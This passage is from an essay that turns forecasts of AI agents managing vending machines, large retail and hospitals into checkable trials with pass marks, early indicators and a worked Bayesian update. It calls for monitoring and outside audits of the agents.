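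An outside body should hold the register and check a sample of the accounts. According to technews, Andon Labs acknowledges that many unattended AI businesses could cause more accidents, and says strong automated monitoring has to come first. Researchers could also use the records from that monitoring to measure how often the agents needed stopping.

### What would count as success

Petersson's estimates become checkable once each has a trial and a pass mark. These criteria test ability, the reading that fits his words best:

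| Estimate | Trial | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vending company, June 2026 | An agent using a model released by then runs 100 machines for six months and wins some of the sites itself | Profit at most 10 per cent below that of 100 similar machines under human managers |
| Large retail, June 2028 | An agent sets prices, orders and rotas in 251 shops for a year that includes Christmas | Profit at most 2 points below that of the human-managed shops |
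| Health care administration, June 2031 | An agent handles purchasing, billing and scheduling in 41 hospitals for a year | Administrative costs at most 5 points higher than in 41 other hospitals, and no longer waits |
| Whole hospital, June 2031 | An agent also sets staffing, for at least 70,000 patients and as many under human managers | Results rule out a rise in the death rate from 4 to 4.3 per cent |

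The sample sizes for the first three come from the formula, assuming results vary by 25 per cent between vending machines and by 8 points between shops or hospitals.

In every sector, the agent should also do at least as well as conventional software. It should cause no more legal breaches or resignations than human managers do, and helping it should take less than a tenth of the management time it replaces. Without this limit on help, a company could pass the test by paying people to redo the agent's work.

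The vending date has already passed, but a trial could still test that estimate by using a model from June 2026. If only models from 2027 can pass the trial, the estimate was about a year too early. For the other two sectors, the trial would have to finish by the date in the table. If nobody runs one, the estimate of ability would be untested, but that wouldn't show it was wrong.

Adoption needs a separate test, in which businesses' failure to use AI does count against the estimate. A reasonable threshold is that AI makes most of the management decisions in businesses that account for a tenth of a sector's sales. If large retail is nowhere near that threshold in June 2028, anyone who took "maybe two years" as a forecast of adoption will have been wrong, however good the software is.

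### Early signs

Some evidence will arrive well before the deadlines. For vending, the most useful would be audited accounts from Andon Labs' office machines, with a count of interventions. A record score on Vending-Bench 2 would be less useful, because nobody knows what balance on it corresponds to running a vending company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit a similar weakness in their forecasts of automated programming, because nobody knows what score on METR's test would correspond to replacing programmers. If scores keep rising while people have to correct the agents as often as before, the vending estimate should move later.

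In retail, the clearest sign of an earlier date would be a large chain announcing a randomised trial by autumn 2027. An earlier date would also be more likely if Walmart's merchants rejected fewer of Wally's proposals over time and outside checks did not find more errors. A law requiring a person to approve each price would delay when AI is allowed to run a large retailer, but not when it is able to.

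For health care, a useful figure is the share of initial refusals that physicians reverse in Medicare's pilot. A fall from nearly 60 per cent, as in Texas, to below 10 per cent, without patients winning more appeals, would be good evidence that AI could handle insurance approvals. It would be much weaker evidence that AI could staff a ward, for which a hospital trial starting by 2029 would be a better sign. A death that investigators blamed on an AI's staffing plan could delay permission by years, even if human managers made similar mistakes more often.

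How far a sign should move an estimate depends on how much likelier it is if the estimate is right. Suppose somebody gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will be able to manage large retail by June 2028. They think a chain would announce a trial by autumn 2027 with a probability of 60 per cent if AI is on course, and 20 per cent if it isn't. If autumn passes without an announcement, the new probability is:

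(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25 per cent

An announcement would instead raise it to 67 per cent. The trial's results could then move it much further in either direction.
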